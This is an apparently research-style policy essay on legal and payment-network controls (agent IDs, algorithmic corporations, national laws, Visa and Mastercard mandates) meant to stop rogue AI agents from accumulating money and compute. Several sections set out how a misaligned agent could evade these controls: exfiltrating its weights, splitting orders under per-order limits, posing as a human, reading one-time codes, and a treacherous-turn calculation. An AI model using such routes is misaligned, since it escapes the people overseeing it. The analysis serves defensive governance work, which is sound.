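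A seller could test whether a customer is human. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use for this, are unreliable, and Chan and colleagues treat similar tests as a stopgap. When agents are rare, a test can also turn away more people than agents. Suppose a server company receives 1,000 orders without an ID, ten of them from agents. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of people and catches half the agents would turn away about 50 real customers to stop five agents. Refusing every order without an ID would stop all ten agents but turn away 990 real customers.

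A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and unique person, ideally without revealing who they are. If sellers asked every customer for either an agent ID or a personhood credential, an order with neither would be suspicious, and sellers would lose few honest customers by refusing it.

Reid and colleagues want the credential for another reason, to stop one actor from posing as many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. Reid and colleagues propose limiting each person to one root credential and tying every agent to such a credential. A seller could then limit how many servers a person's agents rent in total, which checking each agent separately cannot do.

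The burden would fall mostly on people who have nothing to do with agents, because everyone who wanted to rent a server or open an account would need a credential. Existing ways of tying an account to one person use state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which Reid and colleagues say are not easy to scale. Anyone without such documents could lose access. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, even if the authorities rarely use their power to identify anyone.

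The credential would also prove only that a person exists, not that the person placed the order. A user could hand one to an agent as easily as the Estonian e-resident shares his login, and people could sell theirs. A limit on each credential would at least make every sale worth less, since a rogue population of agents would need another seller each time it reached the limit. Personhood credentials would probably do more to slow large populations than to stop a single agent.

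### Standards and public registers by late 2026

The International AI Safety Report update by Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that technical frameworks for agent identity were at an early stage, and that it was "too early to assess" whether they would prove effective or practical at scale. In their August 2026 assessment, Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no widely trusted issuer to make agents' credentials meaningful. Commercial platforms can issue IDs to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, so self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues would like something like Let's Encrypt for agents, perhaps run by a standards body with government money, but report that no standards body has taken this on. Their assessment analyzes the system's parts and does not measure whether IDs reduce harm.

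The standards Reid and colleagues recommend include decentralised identifiers, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised. An agent's operator creates one from a cryptographic key and proves control of it by signing messages. A verifiable credential then attaches a signed claim to the identifier, such as an auditor's approval. These identifiers cost almost nothing to create, so they do little to limit the number of agents unless somebody ties the identifiers to people. Reid and colleagues also recommend Web Bot Auth, a method developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force that lets an agent sign its requests to a website. It helps honest agents identify themselves, but the website's operator has to decide what to do about unsigned requests.

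Existing login standards only partly fill the gap. OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, gives software limited access to a user's account. Its tokens work service by service and, as Chan and colleagues note, cannot connect an agent's activity across services or link sub-agents to their parent. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government also has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

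No government appears to require people to register their agents as of mid-November 2026. Estonia has come closest. On 12 November its cabinet approved a bill that would "let people register a unique agent code" (Teige 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Registration would be optional. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, told ERR News that the government was "creating an opportunity for people to register an additional code". A central database would show which agent acts for whom, so that public and private services could tell people from the software working for them. Companies could not register agents at first, and each person could register only one.

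The bill met strong opposition. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments and called the draft dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration alone "gives us nothing" unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as the country's ID cards do. This is the forgery problem that Chan and colleagues try to solve with signatures. According to UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, the president of Estonia's IT association asked who is liable when an agent submits a user's data to the state, and argued that the person should be.

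In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft that would create a category of registered agents called custodial user agents. The user would have to authorise such an agent "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", according to the definition quoted in Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). Online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to provide an interface for these agents. Platforms could not change that interface to unreasonably block authorised agents, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

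Warner's draft, which he has published for comment before introducing a bill, covers only agents that seek this access. Even so, it would provide part of the incentive that Chan and colleagues were looking for, because registered agents could enter shops that now block them. But most of the draft is about competition and consumer protection, and an agent looking for a server could still go to a smaller company that the rules do not cover.

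## Registered corporations for agents, each with a human owner

Estonia's code would show which agent acts for whom, but it would not help a court find the agent's money or collect payment for damage the agent causes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose that agents hold everything they own through an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AIs.

Like any other company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Every order carrying the company's digital certificate would legally be its act, and it could act in no other way. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. Arbel and colleagues accept the harsh consequence that an A-corp could not, because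 the law would recognise no separate agent inside it to blame.

Existing company law already allows part of this. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) argues that American statutes on limited liability companies, a common and flexible type of firm, can already let software make contracts and own property. Since 2021, Wyoming has let people form such a company as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which members govern partly through code on a blockchain. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that these laws recognise the organisation and not any AI inside it, and that no AI system anywhere is yet a legal person. An A-corp would also give legal recognition only to the organisation, so its new features are mostly the certificate, the disclosure of owners and a public register to check them against.

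### Thin and thick identity

Registration provides thin identity, the tie between an agent's acts and a human. An investigator can trace the agent to its company through the certificate, and the company to a person through the ownership record. That person could lose everything they had put into the company, but normally nothing more. Courts could hold the owner liable for more in the same cases as for ordinary companies, such as when an owner leaves the company without enough money or uses it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues favor this limit because it would attract people to register, and because making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented doesn't reduce harm. They would tighten the rule if experience proved them wrong.

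Thick identity means telling agents apart well enough to penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. Agents raise the same problem with far more copies, and nobody can look inside them to see which ones share a goal.

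The A-corp is meant to work without a regulator knowing how many AIs each company contains. It relies on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that anyone who can take away an agent's resources, above all its compute, can influence how it behaves. Omohundro and Bostrom saw an agent's need for resources as a reason to expect trouble, while the thesis treats it as a means of control. An AI that holds the master key to a company's assets has good reason to share it only with AIs that have the same goals. In one of the paper's examples, an AI told to book a flight to Istanbul will not give full access to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, though it might let the copy look up car prices. If it mistakenly gives full access to an AI with different goals, the two will spend the company's money working against each other until none is left. The surviving companies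 should therefore be those that act as single agents.

To support the claim that AIs respond to penalties, Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models adjust. The simulation shows how models act in a game with stated stakes, which is weaker evidence than conduct in a real business. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a preprint, accepts their account of the problem but objects that their solution treats agents as persistent and stable when they are not. A more basic problem for anyone worried about resource acquisition is that this kind of selection rewards companies whose AIs agree with one another, whatever they agree on. A company whose AIs all share a goal that its owner never intended would survive as easily as an honest one.

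### One purchase, from credential to confiscation

The national register would hold each company's number, its owners and its public keys. The company signs its orders with a matching private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The register could also record limits on each key, such as the kinds of asset or markets it covers, a closing date, or a $10,000 cap on commitments.

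Suppose the shopkeeper's price-checking agent now works through an A-corp into which she has paid $30,000. The AI in charge gives a sub-agent a key that can rent servers for up to $10,000. The sub-agent signs an order for a year's lease at $14,000. The seller's software looks up the company, verifies the signature and refuses the order because it exceeds the limit. The sub-agent then asks for six months at $7,000, the check succeeds, and the company pays. As before, the program queries two competitors' websites so often that they go down, and this time their owners lose $40,000.

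The competitors trace the server to the seller, who has the signed order. Through the register, they identify a company to sue, and a court awards them the $40,000. The company's bank pays them the remaining $23,000, the seller closes the server, and the state can dissolve the company. The shopkeeper loses her $30,000 but keeps her house. Her competitors are $17,000 short, unless they persuade the court that she gave the company too little money for what it was doing. The judgment reaches both the server and the agent's money, which revoking an agent ID did not. It doesn't affect the model, and the shopkeeper could found another company the following week.

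If the spending limit applies to each order, it would not cap the sub-agent's total spending. At early 2024 prices, $10,000 rents a server with eight H100s for about 18 days. The sub-agent could place ten such orders with ten sellers in an afternoon, and all ten would pass the check. The register would record permissions but not purchases. This weakens Arbel and colleagues' comparison of a refused order to a card payment over the cardholder's limit, because a card issuer sees every purchase on the card. To cap the total, sellers would have to report each sale to the register, or the company's bank would have to track the total.

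### The "effectively unbanked" copy

Arbel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that tries to copy its own weights out of its developer's control. A model working inside an A-corp can make a second copy there, but the copy has to run on a share of the company's money. Whatever the copy spends is no longer available to the original, which discourages careless copying.

Suppose instead that the model hides its weights at a secret web address. They compare such a file to DNA in a test tube, because it does nothing until somebody runs it. Running it takes compute, and buying compute takes money and a willing seller. The copy has no company, so it cannot own an account or make a contract that a court would enforce, which leaves it "effectively unbanked". A seller can sue a registered customer that breaks a contract, but has nobody to sue if the hidden copy does. Sellers would therefore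 rather deal with registered companies, and the copy would struggle to find a machine to run on.

The argument assumes that most agents already trade through A-corps, and even then it only describes what sellers would prefer. The right to sue matters a lot to a lender, or to a supplier who delivers goods before payment, but much less to someone who rents out servers by the hour, takes payment in advance and can switch the machine off when the money stops. An agent without a bank account can also still hold money in a self-custody wallet, which needs no bank's consent. A copy that breaks into other people's machines, as the models did in the tests by Air and colleagues, doesn't need to rent servers from anyone.

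The remaining limit is higher rent, because the copy can rent compute only from the few sellers who don't care who it is. As the growth table above showed, higher rent can stop copies that earn their money through ordinary work but is unlikely to stop copies that steal.

### Why they would make registration compulsory

Arbel and colleagues don't expect the market to bring about enough registration by itself, for four reasons. The victims of an accident never chose to deal with the agent, so they had no chance to ask for its credentials. An agent that wants to avoid responsibility can lie about who it is. Some sellers, such as money launderers, want anonymous customers. Others would rather not know who their customers are, because checking costs money and a seller who never asked is harder to blame. The last two reasons also apply to sellers of compute, and those Wijk described in 2024 didn't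 need to be criminals to rent to strangers.

Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents that take economically significant actions to be registered and show their credentials, and requiring businesses to check them. They suggest making a seller who fails to check jointly liable for the harm, shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system, and making false credentials a civil or criminal offence. They also describe a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Cloud computing is not on that list, though a government might count it as infrastructure. If it did not, the lighter version would not cover purchases of compute, which matter most here.

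Joint liability would give sellers a financial reason to check orders only if courts can trace the harm back to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seller makes $1,700 on a month's rental of eight H100s, and that one unchecked order in 200 comes from a rogue agent that does $1 million of damage. If courts trace half of these cases to the seller, an unchecked order carries an expected cost of $2,500, which exceeds the profit, so the seller should start checking. If they trace one in ten, the expected cost is $500, and the seller still makes money without checking. A seller who prefers not to know will also keep poor records, which makes tracing harder.

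The duty has a larger gap on the customer's side. Arbel and colleagues promise that humans buying for themselves would face no new checks, so an agent could pose as a person to avoid showing a certificate, just as it could with an agent ID. Personhood credentials would close the gap, but with the drawback described earlier.

One country's law does not settle the matter either. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned that companies can easily move to whichever legal system suits them, and that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they charter. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could make registration a condition of access to their markets and to compute. For that threat to work, sellers of compute would have to refuse unregistered buyers.

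### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government proposed something similar on 29 May 2026, when it sent Argentina's Congress a new company law. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers companies that run their ordinary business with autonomous algorithms or AI agents and no employees. Such a company would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause, and its name would include the word "Automatizada".

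Arbel, Goldstein and Salib responded in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They approved of the liability rule but called the name "a label, not a leash". They argued that without a register of keys or disclosure of the owners, a victim cannot find out whose agents did the damage. Argentina's inspector general of justice, Alejandro Ramírez, has since answered part of this. According to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*, he said that the bill covers only companies that identify their partners or final beneficiaries. That would give a court someone to look for once it knew which company was responsible, but it would not connect a particular agent to a particular company.

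Argentina's bill would require more human involvement than its publicity suggests. Milei wanted human shareholders to be optional and called limited liability a precondition for such companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous form, a DAO, would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply. In August, Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the government's senators, announced changes that would require identifiable responsible humans in automated companies too. The Senate was still debating the bill after that announcement, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone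 empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026) asks whether these companies would own enough to match the size of their dealings, since the only thing a creditor could seize might be the computers. A company that rented its computers would not have even those. This is a serious problem for victims but a smaller one for limiting accumulation, because a company with nothing to seize has little to spend. The exception is an agent that spends its income on new copies as soon as it comes in, so its wealth is in running copies and its bank balance stays small. Freezing the account would still stop copies that share it, because none of them could pay the next week's rent, but if each copy had its own company, each would require a separate court order.

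Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, and they note that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T has less reason to do so, because it is not trying to survive a seizure. If founding a company costs $500, the population in the starting case above grows by about 8% a week instead of 10%. Finding human owners for all the companies would probably be a bigger obstacle than the fee.

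### Lawful wealth in the hands of a patient agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan, arguing that companies run by AIs would have a "master key" to the financial, economic and political systems. AI safety researchers have a more specific version of this fear, the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Until then, such an agent would file its accounts, pay its taxes and keep every contract, so an A-corp would let it build wealth and a good reputation under the law's protection.

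Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will look for resources with or without A-corps, and that a court can confiscate assets it can see. They also argue that an agent has more to lose by turning rogue if it can steadily earn money and spend it on its goals lawfully. They expect companies that profit from trade to help defend the legal order against any company that attacks it, and they hope the tools companies develop to watch their own sub-agents will help humans watch the companies.

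The second point can be put as a comparison. Suppose an agent expects to gain L from staying within the law, and W if it breaks away and succeeds, which it does with probability p. If it fails, it loses everything. An agent that cares only about the expected result breaks away when

p × W > L

Suppose a successful breakaway is worth W = 50 to an agent running a small company, and staying lawful is worth L = 1. If the chance of success, p, is 1%, breaking away is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. If lawful trading raises L to 10, the agent has ten times as much to lose. But money also buys compute, hired help and copies in other countries, and if it has raised p to 30%, breaking away is now worth 15, more than the 10 the agent would give up. The lawful path restrains the agent only while wealth raises L faster than it raises p. The reply therefore assumes that the agent never becomes strong enough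 to defeat a seizure, although the scheme is meant to let successful agents become richer.

Confiscation also works only if it happens in time. A court needs grounds to seize assets, and an agent that waits for the right moment to misbehave gives it none beforehand. Once the agent misbehaves, it can convert a bank balance into prepaid compute or tokens faster than most courts can issue an order.

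The owner may be a better check on the agent's wealth. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues observe that an owner whose aims differ from the agent's could take all the company's money as dividends and close the company. The owner needs no evidence of wrongdoing to do so. But this weakens the second half of their reply, because an agent whose owner can empty the company has little to lose by leaving. They suggest that an owner might pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. How much wealth a misaligned agent could lawfully build up would then depend largely on how generous its owner was and whether the owner understood what the money was for.

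Arbel and colleagues hope that companies would police one another, but this also depends on the companies being different. If most A-corps ran on a few models with the same hidden goal, they might act on it together. Elsewhere in the paper, Arbel and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that voters could require varied training methods, or could let a company grow only as it built up a record of trustworthiness. Varied training might help, but a trust record would do little against an agent that behaved well in order to be trusted.

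### Making a human, an insurer or a deposit answer

Other proposals do not give the agent a company and find another way to compensate the people it harms. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three models. Under sponsor liability, the human who created or operates the agent is liable for everything it does. Under compulsory insurance, the agent must have a policy priced according to its reputation, safety certificates and past performance. The insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the third model, the agent deposits cryptocurrency that victims can claim. The paper recommends starting with sponsors and moving gradually to insurance and deposits. It treats the tight control that a liable sponsor would keep over an agent as a disadvantage, but that control is the main benefit if the goal is to stop agents from accumulating money and compute.

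Sponsor liability could fall on the user, the firm that deploys the agent, or the developer of the model. The user knows what the agent is supposed to do but may have no money. A large developer has money and can change the model, but it sees little of what each user asks for. Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding any of them liable is enough. They compare sponsors to employers, who cannot prevent every wrong their employees commit, and note that the law punishes employees too.

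The hardest case is an agent whose owner can't be found. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that pays for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. The paper proposes a remedy based on maritime law, which lets a claimant have a ship arrested and sold when its owner is distant and hidden behind a chain of companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software without finding the owner. But a ship has to come into port and can't be copied, whereas an agent can copy itself and may never come within a court's reach. A court could still seize whatever the agent keeps with a bank or a known host, though a careful agent would keep little there.

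| Arrangement | The sponsor is poor | The sponsor is dead or missing | The agent has deceived the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor liability | Victims go unpaid | There is nobody to sue | The sponsor may pay but could not have prevented the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer pays | Cover lasts while someone, perhaps the agent, pays the premium | The insurer pays, then may raise the price or cancel |
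| Deposit | Victims claim the deposit | Victims claim the deposit | Victims claim the deposit |
| A-corp | Victims claim the company's assets | The assets stay within reach, but nobody watches the agent | The owner has the power to empty the company and sees no reason to use it |
| Arrest of the agent's assets | A court seizes what it can find | A court seizes what it can find | A court seizes what it can find |

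Insurance and deposits could also slow an agent's growth directly. In the starting case of the growth table, a premium of about $380 a week for each copy would cut growth from 10% a week to about 1%, the same effect as the 10% rise in rent. A deposit of $5,000 for each new copy would stop growth altogether, even if it were refundable. Where income is twice the rent, the population would still grow by about 29% a week with the same deposit. An insurer also has a reason to examine the agent before anything goes wrong, unlike a sponsor who is dead or has been deceived. All this applies only to agents that have to show a policy or a deposit before they can buy, so an unregistered agent could avoid both by finding a careless seller.

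A deposit also favours agents that are already rich. If it has to match the damage an agent could do, only wealthy agents can undertake anything risky, and they no longer need a human's backing.

An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these measures. It borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorry operators, and proposes registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, traceability and a way to suspend an agent's activity. Sponsor liability and insurance don't include a power to suspend, so a fully insured agent can go on accumulating money and compute while its insurer pays the claims.

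### Laws that deny AI personality or property

Several American states have gone in the opposite direction from Argentina. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, land, weather, plants and animals. Idaho and North Dakota passed such laws earlier. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee and counts related bills in twelve states since 2022. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. A challenge to Utah's law by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, was pending at the time.

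The sponsors of these bills want to keep companies from blaming software, though religion and opposition to rights for rivers also explain some of the bills. Oklahoma's sponsor spoke of firms shifting "accidents onto the AI". Ohio's, Representative Claggett, wants courts to hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that if AIs could be defendants, the people who profit from them might escape liability and leave victims to sue a machine that owns nothing. It adds that compulsory insurance or human oversight could guard against this.

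Utah's wording would probably not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI that runs it. Tennessee already combines a ban on AI personhood with a law that recognises DAOs. A bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would go much further by barring AI systems from decision-making roles in companies and voiding any such appointment. It would also bar them from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, discusses what would happen to a company from a state that allows an AI to run it. If Ohio's courts respected the appointment, an agent could register in the other state, and if they didn't, the company's contracts in Ohio would be in doubt.

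A law of this kind works as its supporters intend when the sponsor is solvent and identifiable, because the sponsor cannot blame the software. It doesn't help when the sponsor can't pay or can't be found. It would also prevent every agent from banking in its own name, a restriction that Arbel and colleagues want only for unregistered agents. But an agent that holds the private key to a crypto wallet can spend the coins, whoever legally owns them, if the seller doesn't ask who is buying.

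One provision of Ohio's bill could help a court by attributing everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. That person's creditors could then claim the agent's funds. If one firm trained the model, another runs it and someone else gave the instructions, all three fit that description. If the agent acquired the money after its operator died, the operator's heirs could own funds that only the agent has the key to.

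## Know-your-agent checks at card networks and banks

The A-corp's spending limit failed because nobody kept a running total of the agent's orders. Card networks and banks are better placed to keep one because the payments pass through them. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, which approves or declines it. Since 2025, both networks have been adding know-your-agent checks to this process. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly lets a shop tell which agent it is dealing with, while Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to prove what the customer allowed the agent to do.

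### How Visa checks an agent

Visa registers the company behind an agent. To join Visa's programme for agents, the company must give its legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a tax number or the details of the bank that handles its card payments. It must also join the Visa Agent Registry Service, which lets Visa check the agent's signatures, and Visa must approve it at each stage from testing to live payments. A smaller developer can work through an "agent enabler", a firm that holds the Visa identifier for many agent companies and labels each request with the company that sent it. Chan and colleagues wanted an ID for every running instance, but Visa's register identifies only the company, which must then find the session that went wrong.

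The customer then adds her card. Her bank may ask her to confirm by text message, email, phone call or its app, and it can refuse. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that, according to Visa's *Security and Trust*, works only for the agent it was made for. She also sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone or computer that she unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. Without a passkey, the agent normally cannot create a purchase instruction.

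The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns, shows how developers encode a customer's consent as an instruction. Each instruction contains at least one mandate, with a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold", the amount above which the payment should fail. A preferred shop and quantity are optional. One example is a list of school supplies with a total under $100. Cybersource returns an instruction number, which the agent must supply to get the card details for the purchase. Changing the limit requires a record that the customer has verified her identity.

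In the guide's workflow, the user verifies her identity when she submits the instruction, but not again when she chooses among the products the agent shows her. An agent that skipped this choice and bought something by itself would apparently be limited only by the threshold and the expiry time.

Shops do their part of the check through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The agent attaches a digital signature to each request, with the time, a session number and the number of the key it used. The shop reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Each signature works once, for one page of one website and for either browsing or paying, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. The shop may also receive the customer's email address, phone number or loyalty number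 if the customer has agreed, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). The company that carries the shop's web traffic can run the check instead, against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

Several parties can stop the agent afterwards. The issuer can decline its payments. The customer can cancel the instruction, but in Cybersource's guide the agent sends the cancellation, which is a problem if the agent is misbehaving. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary software send it. Visa can presumably remove a company from its registry, since it decides who enters, but its guide for companies joining the programme doesn't describe how.

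### How Mastercard encodes the customer's limits

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a version 0.1 draft specification developed with Google, defines a chain of signed records in which each record contains the key that must sign the next. The chain begins after an agent has been registered, a step the specification leaves to others. According to a third-party summary, Legal Context Protocol, Mastercard registers agents when their operators join Agent Pay, its payment programme for agents.

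| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | The credential provider, typically the card's issuer | The customer's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the key on her device | About a year |
| Layer 2 | The customer, with her device | Her limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Layer 3, payment part | The agent | The final payment, for the network | About 5 minutes |
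| Layer 3, checkout part | The agent | The final order, for the shop | About 5 minutes |

This version is for a customer who is away when the agent buys. If she is present, she signs the final order herself in the second record, which lasts about 15 minutes, and the agent only passes it on. In the longer version, the payment and checkout parts of layer 3 share a code, so the network and the shop can each confirm that their record belongs to the same purchase. The network does not need to see what was in the basket.

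The limits a customer can sign include amounts, approved shops and payees, permitted items, a budget and a schedule for repeat payments. Mastercard's example is an instruction to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. Software can check the price and the shop, but product names, brands, colours and sizes are for information only.

The specification does not cover key management, but the second record expires after at most 30 days, and the customer must sign again before the agent can keep spending. Expiry is therefore the one safeguard that works even if nobody notices a problem.

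### A registered agent that goes over its limit

Suppose the shopkeeper from the earlier examples lets her agent buy web services from two named sellers for 30 days, with a limit of $500 an order and $1,000 in total. The agent decides it needs more computing power and orders a server with eight H100s for two days, which costs $1,094 at the early 2024 price. The agent signs the payment, but the network checks it against the limits the shopkeeper signed and refuses it. The network would also refuse an order to a third seller who is not on her list.

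The agent then tries ordering 20 hours at a time, at $456 per order. The first two orders pass. A third would bring the total to $1,368, so the network should refuse it, but it can do so only if it has kept a record of the first two. A limit on each order can be enforced without such a record. FARIGATE, which sells software for checking agents' mandates, records budgets and repeat-payment limits under Google's related AP2 standard but does not yet enforce them across purchases.

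That gap greatly affects how much an agent can accumulate. Ten $456 orders a day for 30 days would total $136,800, enough to run about 67 H100s all month, while the $1,000 budget pays for one H100 for about 15 days. Her credit limit would normally block the larger sum, but a company's account might allow it.

The check also passes anything the agent does within its limits. The agent could rent a small server from an approved seller and use it for its own purposes, and both signatures would be genuine. An independent contributor also points out, in a draft on the site of the IETF, the internet standards body, that the limits authorise a purchase without tying it to conditions at the moment the agent acts. If the shopkeeper had already rented a server herself that morning, the agent's order would still be valid.

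### An unregistered agent with an ordinary card

Now suppose an agent running in the shopkeeper's browser orders the same server with her ordinary card. It sends no agent signature, so the shop treats the order like any other customer's. The issuer receives a normal card number, a normal amount and a seller's name. There is no mandate to compare with the order, and the $500 and $1,000 limits do not apply, so only the card's credit limit restricts the purchase.

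Fraud systems, which look for departures from normal behaviour, are the remaining obstacle. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments firm FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server's address, with none of the usual signs of a person using the site. An agent that buys during the day from the shopkeeper's laptop gives these systems much less to detect. If the bank emails a one-time code, an agent that can read her inbox can enter it. The agent can use her bank account in the same way if she has shared her login, as the Estonian e-resident did.

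A registered agent can also become this second kind if it sees the customer's card number, because it can then go back to paying like a person after a refusal. Visa tells agent companies not to keep card numbers, and the token they hold does not work outside the programme. But the agent's application has to collect the number and security code once, when the customer adds her card. The company can and should keep that form out of the model's reach.

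Brodsky wants payment firms to build know-your-agent checks into their fraud systems so that they turn away fewer legitimate agents. A bank could then be stricter with unsigned purchases that it recognises as automated.

### What is live, on trial or only announced

No law requires these checks, which private networks set as conditions for companies that want to join. Visa's live environment is open to companies it approves, but parts of the system were still experimental after the October 2025 launch. Cybersource first issued its guide as a pilot release in September 2025, and in the December revision it still warned that the passkey feature might contain bugs.

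In November 2026, Daly reported on a live pilot by Visa, BILL (which helps firms pay invoices) and Billtrust (which helps suppliers collect payment). An agent starts a payment, Billtrust recognises the agent using the Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL completes the payment. The pilot covers only approved invoices, so the agent has little room to choose what to buy or whom to pay. According to Fintech News Singapore, Mastercard planned in March to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, describes a pilot with the bank Santander in March in which a payment cleared with no person involved at the time.

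The second pilot comes closer to what a cap on agents would need. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, tested an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a Korean card company. The agent managed the euros in Hyundai Card's account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money there. Kinexys checked each request against a signed mandate that Hyundai Card controlled, and Kinexys's own agent then carried out the trade, passed it to a person or refused it. Hyundai Card's agent could not trade by posing as an ordinary customer, because Kinexys held the account. So far this has been a proof of concept with one pair of agents, but later phases are meant to connect one agent to many.

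The broadest effort has only been announced. On 6 September 2026, Ant International, the global payments arm of the Chinese company Ant Group, said it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a common know-your-agent framework. According to *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), the framework should let card networks, digital wallets and online marketplaces recognise agents that another of them already trusts. The companies will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

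Gordon also quotes an April 2026 note by the International Monetary Fund on why agents fit poorly with payment systems. An agent can give different answers to the same request, while payment systems "rely on predictable rules, legal certainty, and clear accountability structures". A mandate is a reasonable response because whatever the agent proposes is checked by a fixed comparison of numbers and names, which gives the same answer every time.

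Most official evidence in Britain predates AI agents that make payments. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 75% of financial firms already used AI and that 55% of the uses involved some automated decisions, though few were fully autonomous. The survey covers firms' own use of AI, so it reveals little about how many of their customers' payments come from agents.

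### What the checks could cap

The card networks built these schemes so that agents could buy things and any disputes could be settled afterwards. Mastercard describes the problem in terms of who bears the risk when an agent overspends or buys from the wrong shop. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, objects that a valid chain of signatures proves that a customer authorised the agent, not that anyone should trust it. Pico has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells a product that scores agents' trustworthiness, but the objection is correct.

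A spending limit, however, would hold a misaligned agent to the same total as an honest one. In the growth table above, each copy of an agent needed $3,830 a week for its server. A $1,000 monthly budget would not support even one copy, whatever the agent earned, if all its compute purchases went through that mandate. Copies that shared the agent's private key would not get around the budget, because the network would count their purchases against the same total.

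However, the customer sets the limit to suit her own purposes. A shopper who wants tennis balls will choose a low limit, but someone who tells an agent to earn as much as possible will want it to reinvest, and may sign a very high limit every month. Cybersource's sample request, which is only an illustration for developers, has a weekly payment with a $10,000 threshold. Neither scheme sets its own ceiling for agents, or a stricter limit for purchases of computing power. The shopkeeper could leave cloud sellers off her list of approved shops, but few customers would think to do that.

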